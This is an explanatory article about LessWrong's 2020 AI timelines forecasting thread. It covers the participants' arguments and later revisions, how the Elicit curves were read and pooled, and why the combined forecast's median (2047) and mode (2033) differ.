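# LessWrong's 2020 "Forecasting Thread: AI Timelines"

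## What was the thread, and how did people post a forecast?

The *Forecasting Thread: AI Timelines* is a page on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and artificial intelligence, where users posted forecasts of when AI will reach human level. Amanda Ngo, Daniel Kokotajlo and Ben Pace opened it in August 2020. Each participant had to spread 100% of probability over all possible dates, including the possibility that AI never reaches human level, rather than name a single year. Participants drew their forecasts as curves with Elicit, a free online tool.

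People in the field call such a set of beliefs an AI timeline, but they differ over which event it should predict. One is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches humans across almost all cognitive work. Another is transformative AI, meaning AI whose economic and social effects are comparable to those of the industrial revolution. The two could arrive at different times, because a collection of specialised systems might transform the economy before any single system could do everything a person can. The organisers asked about "human-level AGI" and let each forecaster decide what that meant. Some readers disputed this choice, and it led a few participants to forecast transformative AI instead.

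### Irpan's revised forecast

The idea for the thread came from *My AI Timelines Have Sped Up* (Irpan, 2020), a blog post published on 18 August 2020. Alex Irpan, a machine-learning researcher interested in robotics, announced a change of mind about AGI, defined as a system that matches or exceeds humans at almost all (95% or more) economically valuable work. A LessWrong commenter thought this hard to measure, because most people farmed two hundred years ago, and machines have since taken over more than 95% of that work while people found other jobs. The post gave a forecast from 2015 alongside a new one.

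| Probability that AGI has arrived | Irpan's 2015 forecast | Irpan's 2020 forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | by 2045 | by 2035 |
| 50% | by 2050 | by 2045 |
| 90% | by 2070 | by 2070 |

Irpan admitted that he had picked the particular years by gut feeling, and he argued only for the direction of the change. Machine learning had surprised him more often than he thought normal over the previous five years, so he widened the span between his 10% and 90% dates from 25 years to 35. In his earlier forecast, he had judged the difficulty of AGI by the research tools of the day, without allowing for better ones. He had also expected the need to label data by hand to hold back larger models, but by 2020 models were learning well from unlabelled text and images.

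In 2015 he had also guessed that half of the progress towards AGI would come from more computation and half from better algorithms. He now put the split at 65% computation and 35% algorithms. He reasoned that this shortens a timeline because worldwide demand for hardware drives computation forward, while new algorithms depend on the much smaller community of researchers.

OpenAI had released the language model GPT-3 in June 2020. It had 175 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network, compared with 1.5 billion in its predecessor, GPT-2. Irpan had moved his dates before people began to experiment with GPT-3, but its results were better than he expected and prompted him to write the post. He still moved his dates by only a few years, because progress in transferring skills from one task to another had disappointed him and he thought learning from unlabelled data might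 work much better for language than for anything else.

His new median was not an outlier at the time. Ajeya Cotra was finishing a long report that used comparisons with biology to estimate how much computation transformative AI would need. In *two year update on my personal ai timelines*, Cotra (2022) recalled the report's main estimates as a roughly 15% chance of transformative AI by 2036 and a median of about 2050.

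One LessWrong commenter found it odd that Irpan's forecast put 10% on the next 15 years and then 40% on the 10 years after that, and thought the first figure should be a good deal higher. Dividing each probability by its number of years gives about 0.7% a year until 2035, then 4% a year until 2045, then 1.6% a year until 2070. Irpan doesn't explain in his post why the yearly chance should jump sixfold in 2035. His older forecast was even stranger, with 40% on the five years from 2045 to 2050. He called it "absurdly skewed" and corrected it.

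The problem is easy to miss in a list of three percentages. jungofthewon, chief operating officer of Ought, which built Elicit, replied that it was much more obvious on a graph, and posted the graph. Someone predicted in another reply that many people would revise their timelines if they saw them drawn. Pace and Kokotajlo proposed a thread for this purpose. Kokotajlo immediately posted his own curve, drafted the question and asked for help with instructions for using Elicit.

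Ngo, who worked at Ought, explained the organisers' reasoning afterwards in *Reflections on AI Timelines Forecasting Thread* (2020). They hypothesised that people would make better predictions if they could see and compare their timelines. Informal predictions were hard to compare because people chose their own intervals and their own ways of expressing confidence. One person might say "30% probability by 2035" and another "highly likely by 2100". Readers can't tell whether these two people disagree, because the first may also think AGI is highly likely by 2100, and the second may also give it a 30% chance by 2035.

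### Ought and Elicit in 2020

Ought was a nonprofit research organisation whose mission was to automate and scale open-ended reasoning (Ought, 2020). After winding up an earlier line of experiments at the end of 2019, its staff built Elicit to apply that mission to judgmental forecasting, in which a person weighs considerations and settles on a probability instead of running a statistical model. Ought's *Judgmental forecasting today* (2020) acknowledged that users still did most of the work. Elicit let them build, save and share a distribution, and receive an alert when prediction markets moved. Ought hoped that software would gradually take over some of the reasoning, and that forecasting would be a good place to learn how people can safely delegate thinking to machines.

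The timelines thread was one of several trials that Ought ran that summer. In July, Ought had invited readers of the Effective Altruism Forum to submit questions whose answer was a number or a date. Ngo and a colleague, Eli Lifland, would forecast each one in an hour or less. One reader asked when OpenAI would have earned $100 million from selling access to its models, assuming it ever did. The forecaster replied with a curve whose median was 17 April 2022, and listed the smaller questions behind it. Ought wanted to find out whether readers could learn more from a distribution than from a paragraph of text, and whether people who exchanged distributions would find their disagreements faster. In the LessWrong thread, Ought tested the same ideas with people who already had strong opinions about AI timelines.

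Elicit has since become an AI research assistant for scientists. It separated from Ought as a public benefit corporation with $9 million in seed funding. *AI-powered research is now multiplayer* (Mohanty and Annamalai, 2026) describes a product for synthesising evidence and running research agents.

### Posting a forecast

Participants first opened a blank question in Elicit and filled in bins. Each bin had a minimum date, a maximum date and the probability that AGI would arrive between them. Someone who gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving before 2050 could leave the minimum empty, type 2050 as the maximum and enter 50%. Elicit treated an empty minimum as the start of the question's range. Participants could add as many bins as they wanted, and Elicit turned them into a curve.

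The graph covered 1 January 2021 to 1 January 2100, and buttons beside it let people place probability before or after those dates. Everything after the start of 2100 went into a single category, which also included "never". Someone who expected AGI in 2120 would therefore have posted the same forecast as someone who thought it impossible, and readers could distinguish the two only by their written comments.

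Elicit also smoothed the joins between bins, which sometimes altered a forecast. Ethan Perez, a participant, meant part of his forecast to be flat up to 2100, but later found that the smoothing had made it slope downwards.

Participants then clicked "Save snapshot", which stored the distribution at a permanent web address, and copied that address into a comment on LessWrong, with a screenshot if they wished. Anyone who refreshed the page before copying the address lost the link. One participant copied the wrong address, which opened a uniform distribution, and Ngo explained that only the link to the snapshot would lead to the forecast.

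To compare two forecasts, a user opened one snapshot, pasted the other's address into an import box, named the curves and saved the result as a new snapshot. The organisers illustrated this with Irpan's two forecasts, showing the 2015 curve in green and the 2020 curve in orange. Pace did the same during the discussion when he wondered how much he disagreed with Kokotajlo.

People could answer with just a curve. For "extra credit", the organisers invited them to explain their reasoning, and to plot the forecast of someone they disagreed with and guess why the two forecasts differed. LessWrong users could vote on each answer as on any other comment. The organisers placed an overlay of the most popular forecasts at the top of the page, along with a mixture, which is a single forecast that averages everyone's probabilities at each date, weighted by votes.

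### How to read the curves

Elicit usually displayed a forecast as a density curve, also known as a probability density function (PDF). The curve's height shows how probable each date is relative to the others, and the area under it between two dates is the probability that AGI arrives between them. A cumulative curve (CDF) shows the same forecast as a running total, so its height at any date is the probability that AGI has arrived by then. An invented forecast with four bins shows how the two curves are related.

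| Bin | Probability | Probability per year | Running total at end of bin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021–2030 | 10% | 1.0% | 10% |
| 2031–2040 | 30% | 3.0% | 40% |
| 2041–2099 | 40% | about 0.7% | 80% |
| 2100 or later, or never | 20% | not on the graph | 100% |

The third column gives the height of the density curve, and the fourth gives points on the cumulative curve. The mode is the most likely date, where the density curve peaks. Here the peak is in the 2030s. The 2041–2099 bin holds more probability than the 2030s bin, but its 40% is spread over 59 years. Before smoothing, the curve is flat across the 2030s; smoothing would give it one peak somewhere in that decade.

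The median is the date by which the forecaster gives a 50% chance that AGI has arrived. The probability reaches 40% by the end of 2040, so the median is the date when another 10 points have been added. That is a quarter of the third bin's probability, and a quarter of its 59 years is a little under 15, which puts the median in the autumn of 2055. This forecaster could truthfully say that the mid-2030s are the most likely time for AGI and also that it will probably not have arrived by 2050. The mode of the thread's combined forecast, 2033, is also earlier than its median, 2047.

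The last bin never appears on the graph, but it affects the median. Suppose the forecaster becomes more doubtful and moves 15 percentage points from the third bin to the fourth, leaving 25% in the third and 35% in the fourth. The peak stays where it was, but the median moves to the summer of 2064. If the last bin held more than half of the probability, the median would be later than 2100 and Elicit could not give a date for it.

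One reader asked for cumulative curves instead of density curves. On a density curve, people have to judge an area by eye to estimate the chance of AGI between two dates, and the peak draws more attention than it deserves. With a cumulative curve, they can subtract the height at the earlier date from the height at the later one. The page shows the organisers' overlay of the leading forecasts in both forms.

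### How many forecasts there were

The thread had twelve forecasts when the *Alignment Newsletter*, a digest of AI safety research, drafted a summary of it, and the mixture of 1 September 2020 combined fourteen. The page later listed twenty answers, but not all of the additions were the posters' own forecasts. In one, a user rebuilt a curve from three probabilities for transformative AI that the writer Holden Karnofsky had published on his blog. Some participants changed their curves while the thread was new. Pace replaced his first attempt after another user called part of it wildly optimistic, and Kokotajlo adjusted his on 23 August.

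## What did participants forecast, and on what grounds?

Ngo later sorted the participants' reasoning into four groups. Participants who thought existing methods would be enough, mainly larger versions of GPT-3, typically expected AGI between 2023 and 2033. Those who thought AGI needed a fundamental breakthrough typically expected it between 2035 and 2060. The third group contained arguments that AGI would arrive after 2100 or never, because people might decide not to build it, a catastrophe might prevent it, or the problem might be too hard. The fourth contained outside-view arguments, which are based on the record of similar cases instead of the details of the case itself.

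Ngo calculated the date range for each assumption by taking the median of the participants' earliest dates and the median of their latest dates. The ranges therefore show when people expected AGI if an assumption turned out to be true, but not how likely they thought that assumption was. Several participants divided their probability among two or three of these assumptions.

### AGI from existing methods

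Ethan Perez gave a 25% chance to prosaic AGI, meaning AGI that researchers reach by scaling and combining existing techniques. His definition of AGI, which he took from the forecasting site Metaculus, was roughly a single model that can see, talk, act and reason. He then broke the path to it into three stages.

| Stage | Chance that it works | Time it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Human-level language | 3/4 | 1.5 to 4.5 years (median 2.5) |
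| Vision | 2/3 | 2 to 6 years (median 4) |
| Action, such as navigating web pages or trading stocks | 1/2 | 0 to 6 years (median 2) |

Multiplying the three chances gives 1/4, provided that each is the chance of a stage working given that the earlier ones did. Adding the times gives 3.5 to 16.5 years from August 2020, which matches Perez's range of 2024 to 2037. Adding the three medians gives a date in early 2029.

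He had the best evidence for the first stage, because researchers could already predict how much a language model would improve as it grew. He thought models could become 1,000 times larger than GPT-3 before communication between chips became a serious obstacle. Techniques such as mixture of experts, in which only part of the network works on each input, might provide the equivalent of another 100-fold increase.

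The other 75% covered worlds where AGI needs several fundamental breakthroughs. Perez spread 60 percentage points evenly over the years up to 2100 and put the remaining 15 on AGI arriving later or never: five in case nobody finds the right insights, five in case there isn't enough computation, and five for unknowns and the tendency to underestimate how long things take. Adam Gleave, who gave him feedback, suggested that breakthroughs should become rarer as researchers use up the easier ones. Perez later agreed to replace the even spread with another participant's outside-view curve, which moved his median from 2046 to 2040.

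Events have followed Perez's sequence quite closely. OpenAI announced GPT-4, which accepted images as well as text, in March 2023, about when he expected the language stage alone to finish. Companies now sell agents that browse the web and write software. Size was only part of the cause. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) lists four drivers that have all kept working: initial training on large datasets, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), more computation while a model answers, and software that lets a model act as an agent. Perez had mentioned reinforcement learning only as an alternative that could take a while to get working.

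Perez's three stages also look incomplete. In the podcast *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) interviewed Ege Erdil, a Google DeepMind researcher whose median for full automation is 2040. Erdil expects robots to do simple physical tasks such as folding laundry at roughly human speed by next year. Perez's 25% was the chance that three particular things would work, and all three can work without producing AGI in the usual, broader sense.

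Kokotajlo started from similar reasoning and reached earlier dates. He gave prosaic AGI a 30% chance, and thought that if transformative AI needed less than a 100,000-fold increase in computation, it would probably arrive within about five years. His forecast put 39% of its probability before 2030 and reached 50% in late 2034.

Kokotajlo explained the argument most clearly in an exchange with Pace. If AGI needs fewer than five more orders of magnitude, he argued, companies can get there with existing money and hardware not yet devoted to AI. If it needs more than seven, it will require new ideas. If it needs between five and seven, someone would have to use up the existing resources and then launch a huge project. Pace thought this middle case was important because people are bad at organising large projects, and he compared it to building the Large Hadron Collider. Kokotajlo thought it was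 less likely than the other two cases combined, and said ten years was enough time for a Manhattan Project anyway.

The five years ended in August 2025 without transformative AI. Kokotajlo had already revised the premise behind his forecast for that period. A year after the thread, he wrote that he had become more aware of how hard it is to scale up computation. Spending more money isn't enough, he wrote, because scaling also takes a lot of software engineering, and an increase of four or more orders of magnitude requires new chip factories. He lowered his probability for 2020–2025, but his median still moved earlier, to 2030.

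His median has since moved both earlier and later. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, by the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group he belongs to, describes most of these changes.

| When Kokotajlo made the forecast | Median |
|---|---|
| Early 2020 | about 2050 |
| August 2020 (the LessWrong thread) | late 2034 |
| November 2020 | 2030, for a "point of no return" |
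| December 2022 | 2027 |
| April 2025 | 2028 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 |

In April 2026, Kokotajlo (2026) moved his median about a year and a half earlier again in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, mainly because AI was getting better at programming faster than he had expected. The next large change came in November, after METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimated that the AI developer Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate and guessed that AI itself caused around 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), a group that includes Kokotajlo, responded in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* by forecasting that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They define this as a system good enough that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers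 without AI. Kokotajlo had previously given a 50% chance that such a system would arrive before 2029. The group also gives a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

Other forecasters think this goes too far. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at under 50%, though "not so far under". In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that METR's evidence concerns the automation of AI research and has no bearing on the step from there to AI that matches experts in everything. That step might depend on collecting data in other fields, which faster AI research wouldn't provide. Erdil sees about a 20% chance that AI will be more competent than any human expert before 2029. Even that would have been a bold forecast in 2020, when a reader called Kokotajlo's curve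 "very extreme" and wanted to bet against it.

Few of the original answers relied on AI speeding up AI research, the effect behind the November forecast. Rohin Shah, who had forecast transformative AI with a quantitative model, mentioned this effect in a later update. He moved his median to roughly 2045, partly because Cotra's report had left out the help researchers would get from AI systems too weak to be transformative.

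### AGI after a breakthrough

Sammy Martin, who posted as SDM, doubted that larger language models would ever amount to AGI. He defined AGI as requiring an agent that can plan towards a goal and carry out the plan. If the world ended up with separate AI services that could together do most useful work, he would say that AGI had never arrived.

Martin used a list of missing capabilities from the computer scientist Stuart Russell: human-like language comprehension, cumulative learning, discovering new kinds of action, and managing one's own mental activity. He added two that AI already had, efficient search and object recognition. He roughly estimated that AI had mastered search around the 1980s and object recognition by 2015, and would master language by about 2025. Those three would have taken about six decades, so he found it odd to expect the other three within one decade. If progress had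 doubled in speed, they would take about three more decades, so he put much of his probability around 2050. He gave 5% to AGI before 2030.

Kokotajlo objected that other trends could be extrapolated just as easily. He said recent growth in computation and in the GPT models suggested that GPT-5 would appear in three years, be 1,000 times larger than GPT-3 and match people on almost all text-based tasks. Martin replied that this argument required scaling to keep working and long-term planning to emerge from it. He saw partial progress on language but almost none on planning, and thought a model that only wrote excellent text would be at most transformative AI.

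Both were partly right. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, two years later than Kokotajlo's extrapolation, but AI systems now do some of the planning that Martin thought would need a separate breakthrough. Another participant, the machine-learning researcher Tim Dettmers, has since built coding agents, and in *My Journey Towards Coding Agents* (Dettmers, 2026) he describes the routine that commercial agents learn. The agents read a bug report, search the code for the cause, write a fix and a script that reproduces the bug, and keep editing until the error disappears. Models can also complete increasingly long programming tasks. In April 2026 Kokotajlo estimated that the length of these tasks, as measured by METR, was doubling every four months.

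Developers train these agents with large-scale reinforcement learning on top of language models. Martin had considered a similar scenario for AGI before 2035, in which researchers add layers for planning and discovering actions to a large GPT model. This approach counts against his separate argument for 2050, in which he treated planning as another milestone that might take a decade. The agents are still weak at cumulative learning. On Patel's podcast, Kokotajlo said current systems are limited by their inefficient use of data, and he expects AI that learns quickly from all sorts of experience only after AI research is fully automated.

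### AGI after 2100, or never

Some participants allowed for the possibility that people might choose not to build AGI. Pace's final forecast put 15% on dates beyond 2100, to cover civilisational collapse, other catastrophes and a "stable state" in which nobody can build AGI unilaterally.

Mati Roy's forecast was much later, with 52% on never and 26% on after 2100, which left about 21% for this century. Roy defined the target unusually strictly, as AI better at any task than any human living in 2020. Roy later noticed that changing "any task" to "any game" led to a much earlier date. Games have clear rules for winning, but cleaning a flat without causing harm is hard to specify. Roy concluded that the old forecast had been about AI that is both capable and able to grasp what people want. Roy's updated forecast put 54% before 2053.

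Dettmers made the technical case for "never". He thought AGI was physically impossible on classical computers because intelligence depends on computation, and computation was close to several hard limits. Engineers can't build structures smaller than atoms, a chip can shed only so much heat from a given area, and light takes time to cross a large machine. Adding chips would eventually stop helping because they have to exchange data, and doubling the number of processors sometimes doubled the training time. He considered a further hundredfold gain in capability realistic and called anything beyond that wishful thinking, although he thought better network designs might add another factor of 10 to 100.

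The only route he could see to AGI before 2100 was quantum computing. If the overhead of error correction grew slowly enough, quantum computers would overtake classical ones in 2035 and be vastly more powerful by 2037. He therefore put a peak at 2035–2037 and the rest of his probability after 2100. His forecast also depended on his definition of AGI, which required a system that makes no "silly" mistakes. He said that if AGI only had to solve problems better than people on average, he would roughly agree with Perez.

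The commenter Veedrac argued that people were "hugely underestimating" the room for scaling. Veedrac agreed that moving data was the bottleneck, but attributed this to particular technologies. An A100, a leading AI chip of the time, could read its 40 gigabytes of fast memory at 1.6 terabytes a second. For $40,000, someone could buy 350 terabytes of solid-state storage, but the whole array would read at only about the same speed and couldn't deliver data that fast to a single chip. New kinds of memory, stacked chips and optical connections could all narrow the gap. Veedrac thought an effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project might reach a quintillion parameters within 15 years, millions of times more than GPT-3.

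Veedrac also answered the point about light with a thought experiment. A signal takes about 5 milliseconds to pass from one neuron to the next, and light travels 1,500 kilometres in that time. A computer the size of the Moon could therefore pass signals between its parts about as quickly as a brain does. This shows that the speed of light doesn't rule out brain-like computation at a huge scale, but it has little to do with whether anyone could afford to build or power such a machine.

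Dettmers has kept his conclusion, but in August 2024 he left research on efficient computation, because its returns were diminishing, and began working on coding agents. In December 2025 he restated the physical argument in an essay called *Why AGI Will Not Happen*. A month later he disclosed that an AI model had produced more than 95% of the essay's text from his dictated thoughts. One of his agents logs in to a conference website and collects the reviews of each paper, the kind of web navigation that Perez had placed in his third stage.

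In the podcast episode *The End of GPU Scaling?*, Dettmers repeated that GPUs, the processors used for AI, won't improve meaningfully. Dan Fu of Together AI replied that developers still leave much of the existing hardware's capacity unused. Dettmers's 2020 forecast that models would "not improve much further" after a couple of years was wrong, regardless of who is right about chips. He overestimated how much capability depended on hardware, and much of the later progress came from how developers trained and used their models.

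Another participant gave a late forecast, with a median of January 2079 and a 39% chance that AGI would arrive after 2100. The participant dated AGI to the first year of radical economic, technological or scientific progress, and expected a long delay between expensive, impressive demonstrations and real economic performance. Automating most of a process may achieve little if the remaining tasks are essential and very hard to automate. The participant later moved the median to around 2060, with about a 25% chance of AGI after 2100, because it had become plausible that society would spend more than 1% of GDP on AI development. The participant still cited regulation, unreliable AI and the difficulty of automating physical labour and management as reasons for a late date.

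The delay has turned out to be short in programming. Kokotajlo reports that Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, was earning over $2.5 billion a year, at an annualized rate, nine months after its release. The participant's argument holds up better outside programming. Dettmers spent more than 100 hours building an agent to handle his email, then timed himself and found that he was faster with Gmail alone. The agent could sort messages and draft replies, but he still had to find, read and correct its drafts.

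### The outside view

One participant, datscilly, applied the rule that things have a 50% chance of lasting twice as long as they already have. This rule requires no knowledge of AI. He dated the search for AGI from 1956, when a conference at Dartmouth College launched AI as a field, so it had lasted 64 years by 2020.

The rule follows from assuming that the present is equally likely to fall at any point in the whole wait, from 1956 to AGI. More than *t* further years remain only if the fraction of the wait that has already passed is smaller than 64/(64 + *t*). Since every fraction between 0 and 1 is equally likely, the probability of this is the same number:

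P(no AGI after *t* more years) = 64 / (64 + *t*)

Under the formula, the chance of no AGI falls to 75%, 50% and 25% after 21.3, 64 and 192 years, exactly the quartiles datscilly stated. These correspond to 2041, 2084 and 2212. The formula also gives an 11% chance of no AGI for 500 years, close to the roughly 10% he considered right.

One reader objected that the rule makes the immediate future the most likely time for AGI. It gives about 1.5% to the first year, and the yearly chance then falls steadily to about 0.4% by 2084. But people in 2020 had good reasons to think AGI wasn't a few months away. The reader suggested moving some probability from the next few years to a later bump, after which the curve could decline as before.

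Choosing what to count is a more serious difficulty. Another commenter proposed counting researchers' work instead of years, so that the field would have a 50% chance of being halfway through the work it needs. If the number of researchers grows exponentially, the total work done doubles every time the field doubles in size, so the median is only one doubling away. The writer Gwern joked that, by similar logic, researchers in a growing field should always believe AGI is about 20 years off. The starting date also matters, since counting from 2012, when the current burst of machine-learning research began, would have given a median of 2028.

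The rule also leaves out every development in AI except the arrival of AGI. By 2026 the wait had lasted 70 years, so the same calculation now gives a median of 2096, twelve years later than it gave in 2020. Every year without AGI adds two years to the median, however much the technology has improved. The past six years don't test the rule either, because it implied only about a 9% chance that AGI would arrive in that time.

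Datscilly combined this estimate with a second one, which assumed that current machine learning scales up to AGI and gave a 50% chance that AGI arrives between 2028 and 2045.

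## What did the combined forecast say, and why do its median and mode differ by 14 years?

The thread's mixture of fourteen forecasts gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 20 June 2047, but its most likely date was 2 November 2033. It put about a 30% chance on AGI arriving before 2036 and about a 20% chance on it arriving after 2100 or never. The participants' own medians ranged from 25 June 2030 to some time after 2100.

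These dates are less exact than they look. Participants interpreted the question in different ways, so the median of 20 June 2047 combines forecasts of different events. For that reason, Ngo published the dates "mostly for curiosity's sake".

### Averaging the forecasts

This formula gives the mixture's probability on any date:

F(t) = w₁F₁(t) + w₂F₂(t) + … + w₁₄F₁₄(t)

Fᵢ(t) is the probability that participant *i* gives to AGI arriving by date *t*. The weight wᵢ is that participant's share of the votes, so the weights add to 1. Statisticians call this weighted average a linear pool.

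The mixture's median usually differs from the average of the participants' medians. Suppose one person gives AGI a 50% chance by 2030 and 90% by 2050, while another gives it 10% by 2050 and 50% by 2090. The average of their medians is 2060, but an equally weighted mixture reaches 50% in 2050, because 90% and 10% average 50%. If the first person has three times as many votes as the second, the mixture gives 70% by 2050 and its median falls somewhere between 2030 and 2050. Nobody could have averaged the thread's medians anyway, because at least one was later than 2100 and Elicit gave no date for it.

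Forecasters normally choose weights based on past accuracy, but nobody has a record of predicting the arrival of AGI. Cunen, Roksvåg and colleagues (2025), in *Combining predictive distributions for time-to-event outcomes in meteorology*, combined two forecasts of when the season's first hard freeze would reach places in Norway and nearby regions. As in the thread, the event might not happen before the forecast period ended, but they could estimate the weights from earlier forecasts and the freezes that followed.

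The organisers used votes instead, which assumes that a comment with twice as many votes deserves twice as much influence. But readers may vote for a clear explanation, or for a conclusion they already agree with. A popular opinion can then count twice, once because several participants hold it and again because readers who share it vote for them. Equal weights would have avoided this double counting. They also perform surprisingly well in many applications, according to *Context-dependent representation of within- and between-model uncertainty* (Howerton, Runge and colleagues, 2023), a review of ways to combine disease forecasts. The thread shows only the vote-weighted version, so readers can't tell how much the votes changed the result.

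### Whether the mixture is too spread out

A linear pool preserves disagreement between forecasters. Howerton and colleagues illustrate this with two bell-shaped forecasts of outbreak cases, one centred on 100 with a standard deviation of 10 and the other on 120 with a standard deviation of 5. The pool has two peaks. Its variance is the average of the two variances plus the variance of the two centres, or 62.5 + 100 = 162.5, so its standard deviation is about 12.7, larger than that of either forecast.

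Gneiting and Ranjan (2011) proved in *Combining Predictive Distributions* that if several different forecasts each have the right spread, their linear pool is too wide. When a forecaster's spread is right, outcomes over many forecasts fall evenly across the percentiles. The pool's percentile for each outcome is the weighted average of the individual percentiles, and these averages cluster towards the middle, so too many outcomes land near the pool's centre and too few in its tails. *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (2024) adds that the excess width grows with disagreement, and the thread's participants disagreed a great deal.

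The extra width from pooling is a defect only if the individual forecasts were already wide enough. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of more than 50 years of research, points out that pooling can correct for overconfidence. One participant in the thread thought the others had drawn their peaks too sharp and their tails too short. If so, the extra width was useful, but we can't determine that from a single event that hasn't happened yet.

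The main alternative is to average dates instead of probabilities. This method takes the date by which each person's cumulative probability reaches 10%, averages those dates, and does the same for every other percentage. In the outbreak example, it produces a single peak at 110 with a standard deviation of 7.5. Howerton and colleagues recommend it when the forecasts are noisy estimates of the same distribution, and recommend the linear pool when the forecasts describe different possible futures. The thread fits the second case better, because someone who thinks larger language models will become AGI and someone who thinks AGI needs a breakthrough disagree about which future is coming. A date halfway between theirs might represent neither future.

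Averaging dates also works badly when some of them are extremely late. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, found that such answers overwhelm the average in a large 2023 survey of AI researchers. Earlier analysts of the survey had averaged probabilities, as the thread's organisers did, but weighted every respondent equally. They got a 20% chance by 2031, 50% by 2047 and 80% by 2110 that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. Adamczewski instead took the median respondent's probability at each date, and merged the question with another about automating every occupation, which researchers expected much later. This gave 20% by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. Together, the two changes made the 50% date 26 years later with the same survey responses, though Adamczewski had very little confidence that taking the median was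 an improvement.

### Where the 14 years come from

Perez's forecast shows how an early peak and a late median can come from the same beliefs. It was itself a mixture, with 25% on AGI from existing methods between 2024 and 2037, 60% on AGI after breakthroughs, spread evenly up to 2100, and 15% on AGI coming later or never. The table below is calculated from those figures and assumes that he spread the 25% evenly too.

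| Period | From existing methods, per year | After breakthroughs, per year | Total per year | Running total at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021–2023 | 0 | 0.76% | 0.76% | 2% |
| 2024–2036 | 1.9% | 0.76% | 2.7% | 37% |
| 2037–2099 | 0 | 0.76% | 0.76% | 85% |
| 2100 or later, or never | – | – | – | 100% |

The peak falls between 2024 and 2037, when both kinds of AGI are possible. But the running total is only 37% when that period ends. The remaining 13 points accumulate at 0.76% a year and take another 17 years, so the median is in late 2053. (Elicit's smoothing probably explains why the forecast he posted had an earlier median, 2046.)

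One reader called Perez's sharp peak "really suspicious". Perez answered that he was fairly confident in existing methods and thought that, if they could produce AGI at all, they would do so in the fairly narrow window from 2024 to 2037. Even if he had lowered the probability he gave existing methods from 25% to 5% and moved the other 20 points to breakthroughs, the peak would have stayed before 2037, though the median would have moved to about 2065. To put the median before 2037 as well, he would have had to raise the 25% to about 41%.

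The thread's combined forecast has a similar shape. The next table divides its probability into periods, using the rounded figures above, and does the same for Holden Karnofsky's 2021 forecast of transformative AI. Karnofsky gave a bit more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100.

| Period | Thread's mixture | Karnofsky |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 to 2036 | 30% (2.0% a year) | 10% (0.7% a year) |
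| 2036 to the median | 20% (1.7% a year, to June 2047) | 40% (1.7% a year, to 2060) |
| The median to 2100 | 30% (0.6% a year) | 17% (0.4% a year) |
| After 2100, or never | 20% | 33% |

The mixture's most likely date is 2033, but only about a quarter of its probability falls by then. The rest is spread over a slow decline up to 2100 and a category for AGI after 2100 or never. Without that category, the median would be around the end of 2041, when the cumulative probability reaches 40%. The category therefore accounts for nearly six years of the 14-year gap between the mode and the median, and the slow decline accounts for the other eight.

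The peak is also easier to move than the median. A participant with a tenth of the votes who put 40% on a two-year period would add 2 percentage points a year to the mixture there, as much as the mixture's yearly average before 2036. The same participant would affect the median far less, because moving that 40% to a different two years changes the median only if it crosses the median date.

Karnofsky's median was 13 years later than the mixture's, but most of the disagreement concerned the period before 2036. The two forecasts gave almost the same yearly probability just after that. If AGI hadn't arrived by 2036, the mixture would give it a 71% chance of arriving before 2100 (50 of the remaining 70 percentage points), and Karnofsky's figures would give transformative AI about 63%. Part of the difference may be because Karnofsky was forecasting transformative AI rather than human-level AGI.

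### What each summary is good for

The peak that stands out on a density curve is only the steepest part of the cumulative curve. The height of the cumulative curve at that point shows how little probability has accumulated by then.

The median is useful for setting the date in an even-odds bet on when AGI will arrive. Redrawing the graph with time on a logarithmic scale can move the mode but not the median. The mode is useful for choosing a single year for a story or an exercise, but it doesn't indicate whether AGI will probably have arrived by then.

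A mean date is a worse summary than the median or the mode. In a 2026 LessWrong post, *What Do You Mean by a Two-Year AGI Timeline?*, Koby Lewis argued that the mean is undefined if AGI may never arrive, according to PulseAugur's *AI experts clarify AGI timeline definitions, favoring median over mean*. Even a tiny probability of "never" rules out a finite mean. The mean can also fail when AGI is certain to arrive eventually. Under datscilly's rule, the median wait is 64 years, but the chance that AGI has not yet arrived falls so slowly that the mean wait is infinite.

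Adamczewski advises against reporting only the 50% year and suggests giving two points, such as the 20% and 80% dates. The thread's forecast could be summarized this way as about a 30% chance of AGI by 2036 and about an 80% chance by 2100. This shows the uncertainty that the mode (2033) and the median (2047) both leave out.

### The dispute over *AI 2027*

Kokotajlo was later involved in a public argument about the same distinction between median and mode. In April 2025 he and his colleagues published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI automates AI research and rapidly surpasses people. By then his median was 2028 and his co-author Eli Lifland's was 2031. A footnote on the front page, quoted in a discussion of *Analyzing a Critique of the AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, explained that the scenario showed "something like our mode" and that their medians were somewhat later.

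Some readers thought this wasn't enough. One critic found it slightly dishonest to build the scenario around the most likely year, and feared that the public would dismiss the whole subject if 2027 passed uneventfully. One of the authors replied that a modal year is acceptable if it lies between roughly the 15th and 85th percentiles and the authors are open about it. The footnote was accurate, but many more people see a year in a title than read a footnote. The team also chose 2027 because it was Kokotajlo's median when they started writing, and Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* said at the launch that changing the date would have been annoying.

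A more technical objection was about how the authors had arrived at a mode. A story built by repeatedly choosing the most likely next event can be faster than the most likely outcome overall. For example, if three steps each have a 60% chance of taking one year and a 40% chance of taking three, choosing the likelier duration each time gives a total of three years, which has only a 22% chance of happening. The most likely total is five years, at 43%, which is also the median. An author replied that by mode they had meant the single most likely year for AI to become a superhuman programmer, and that they had built the rest of the story less mechanically.

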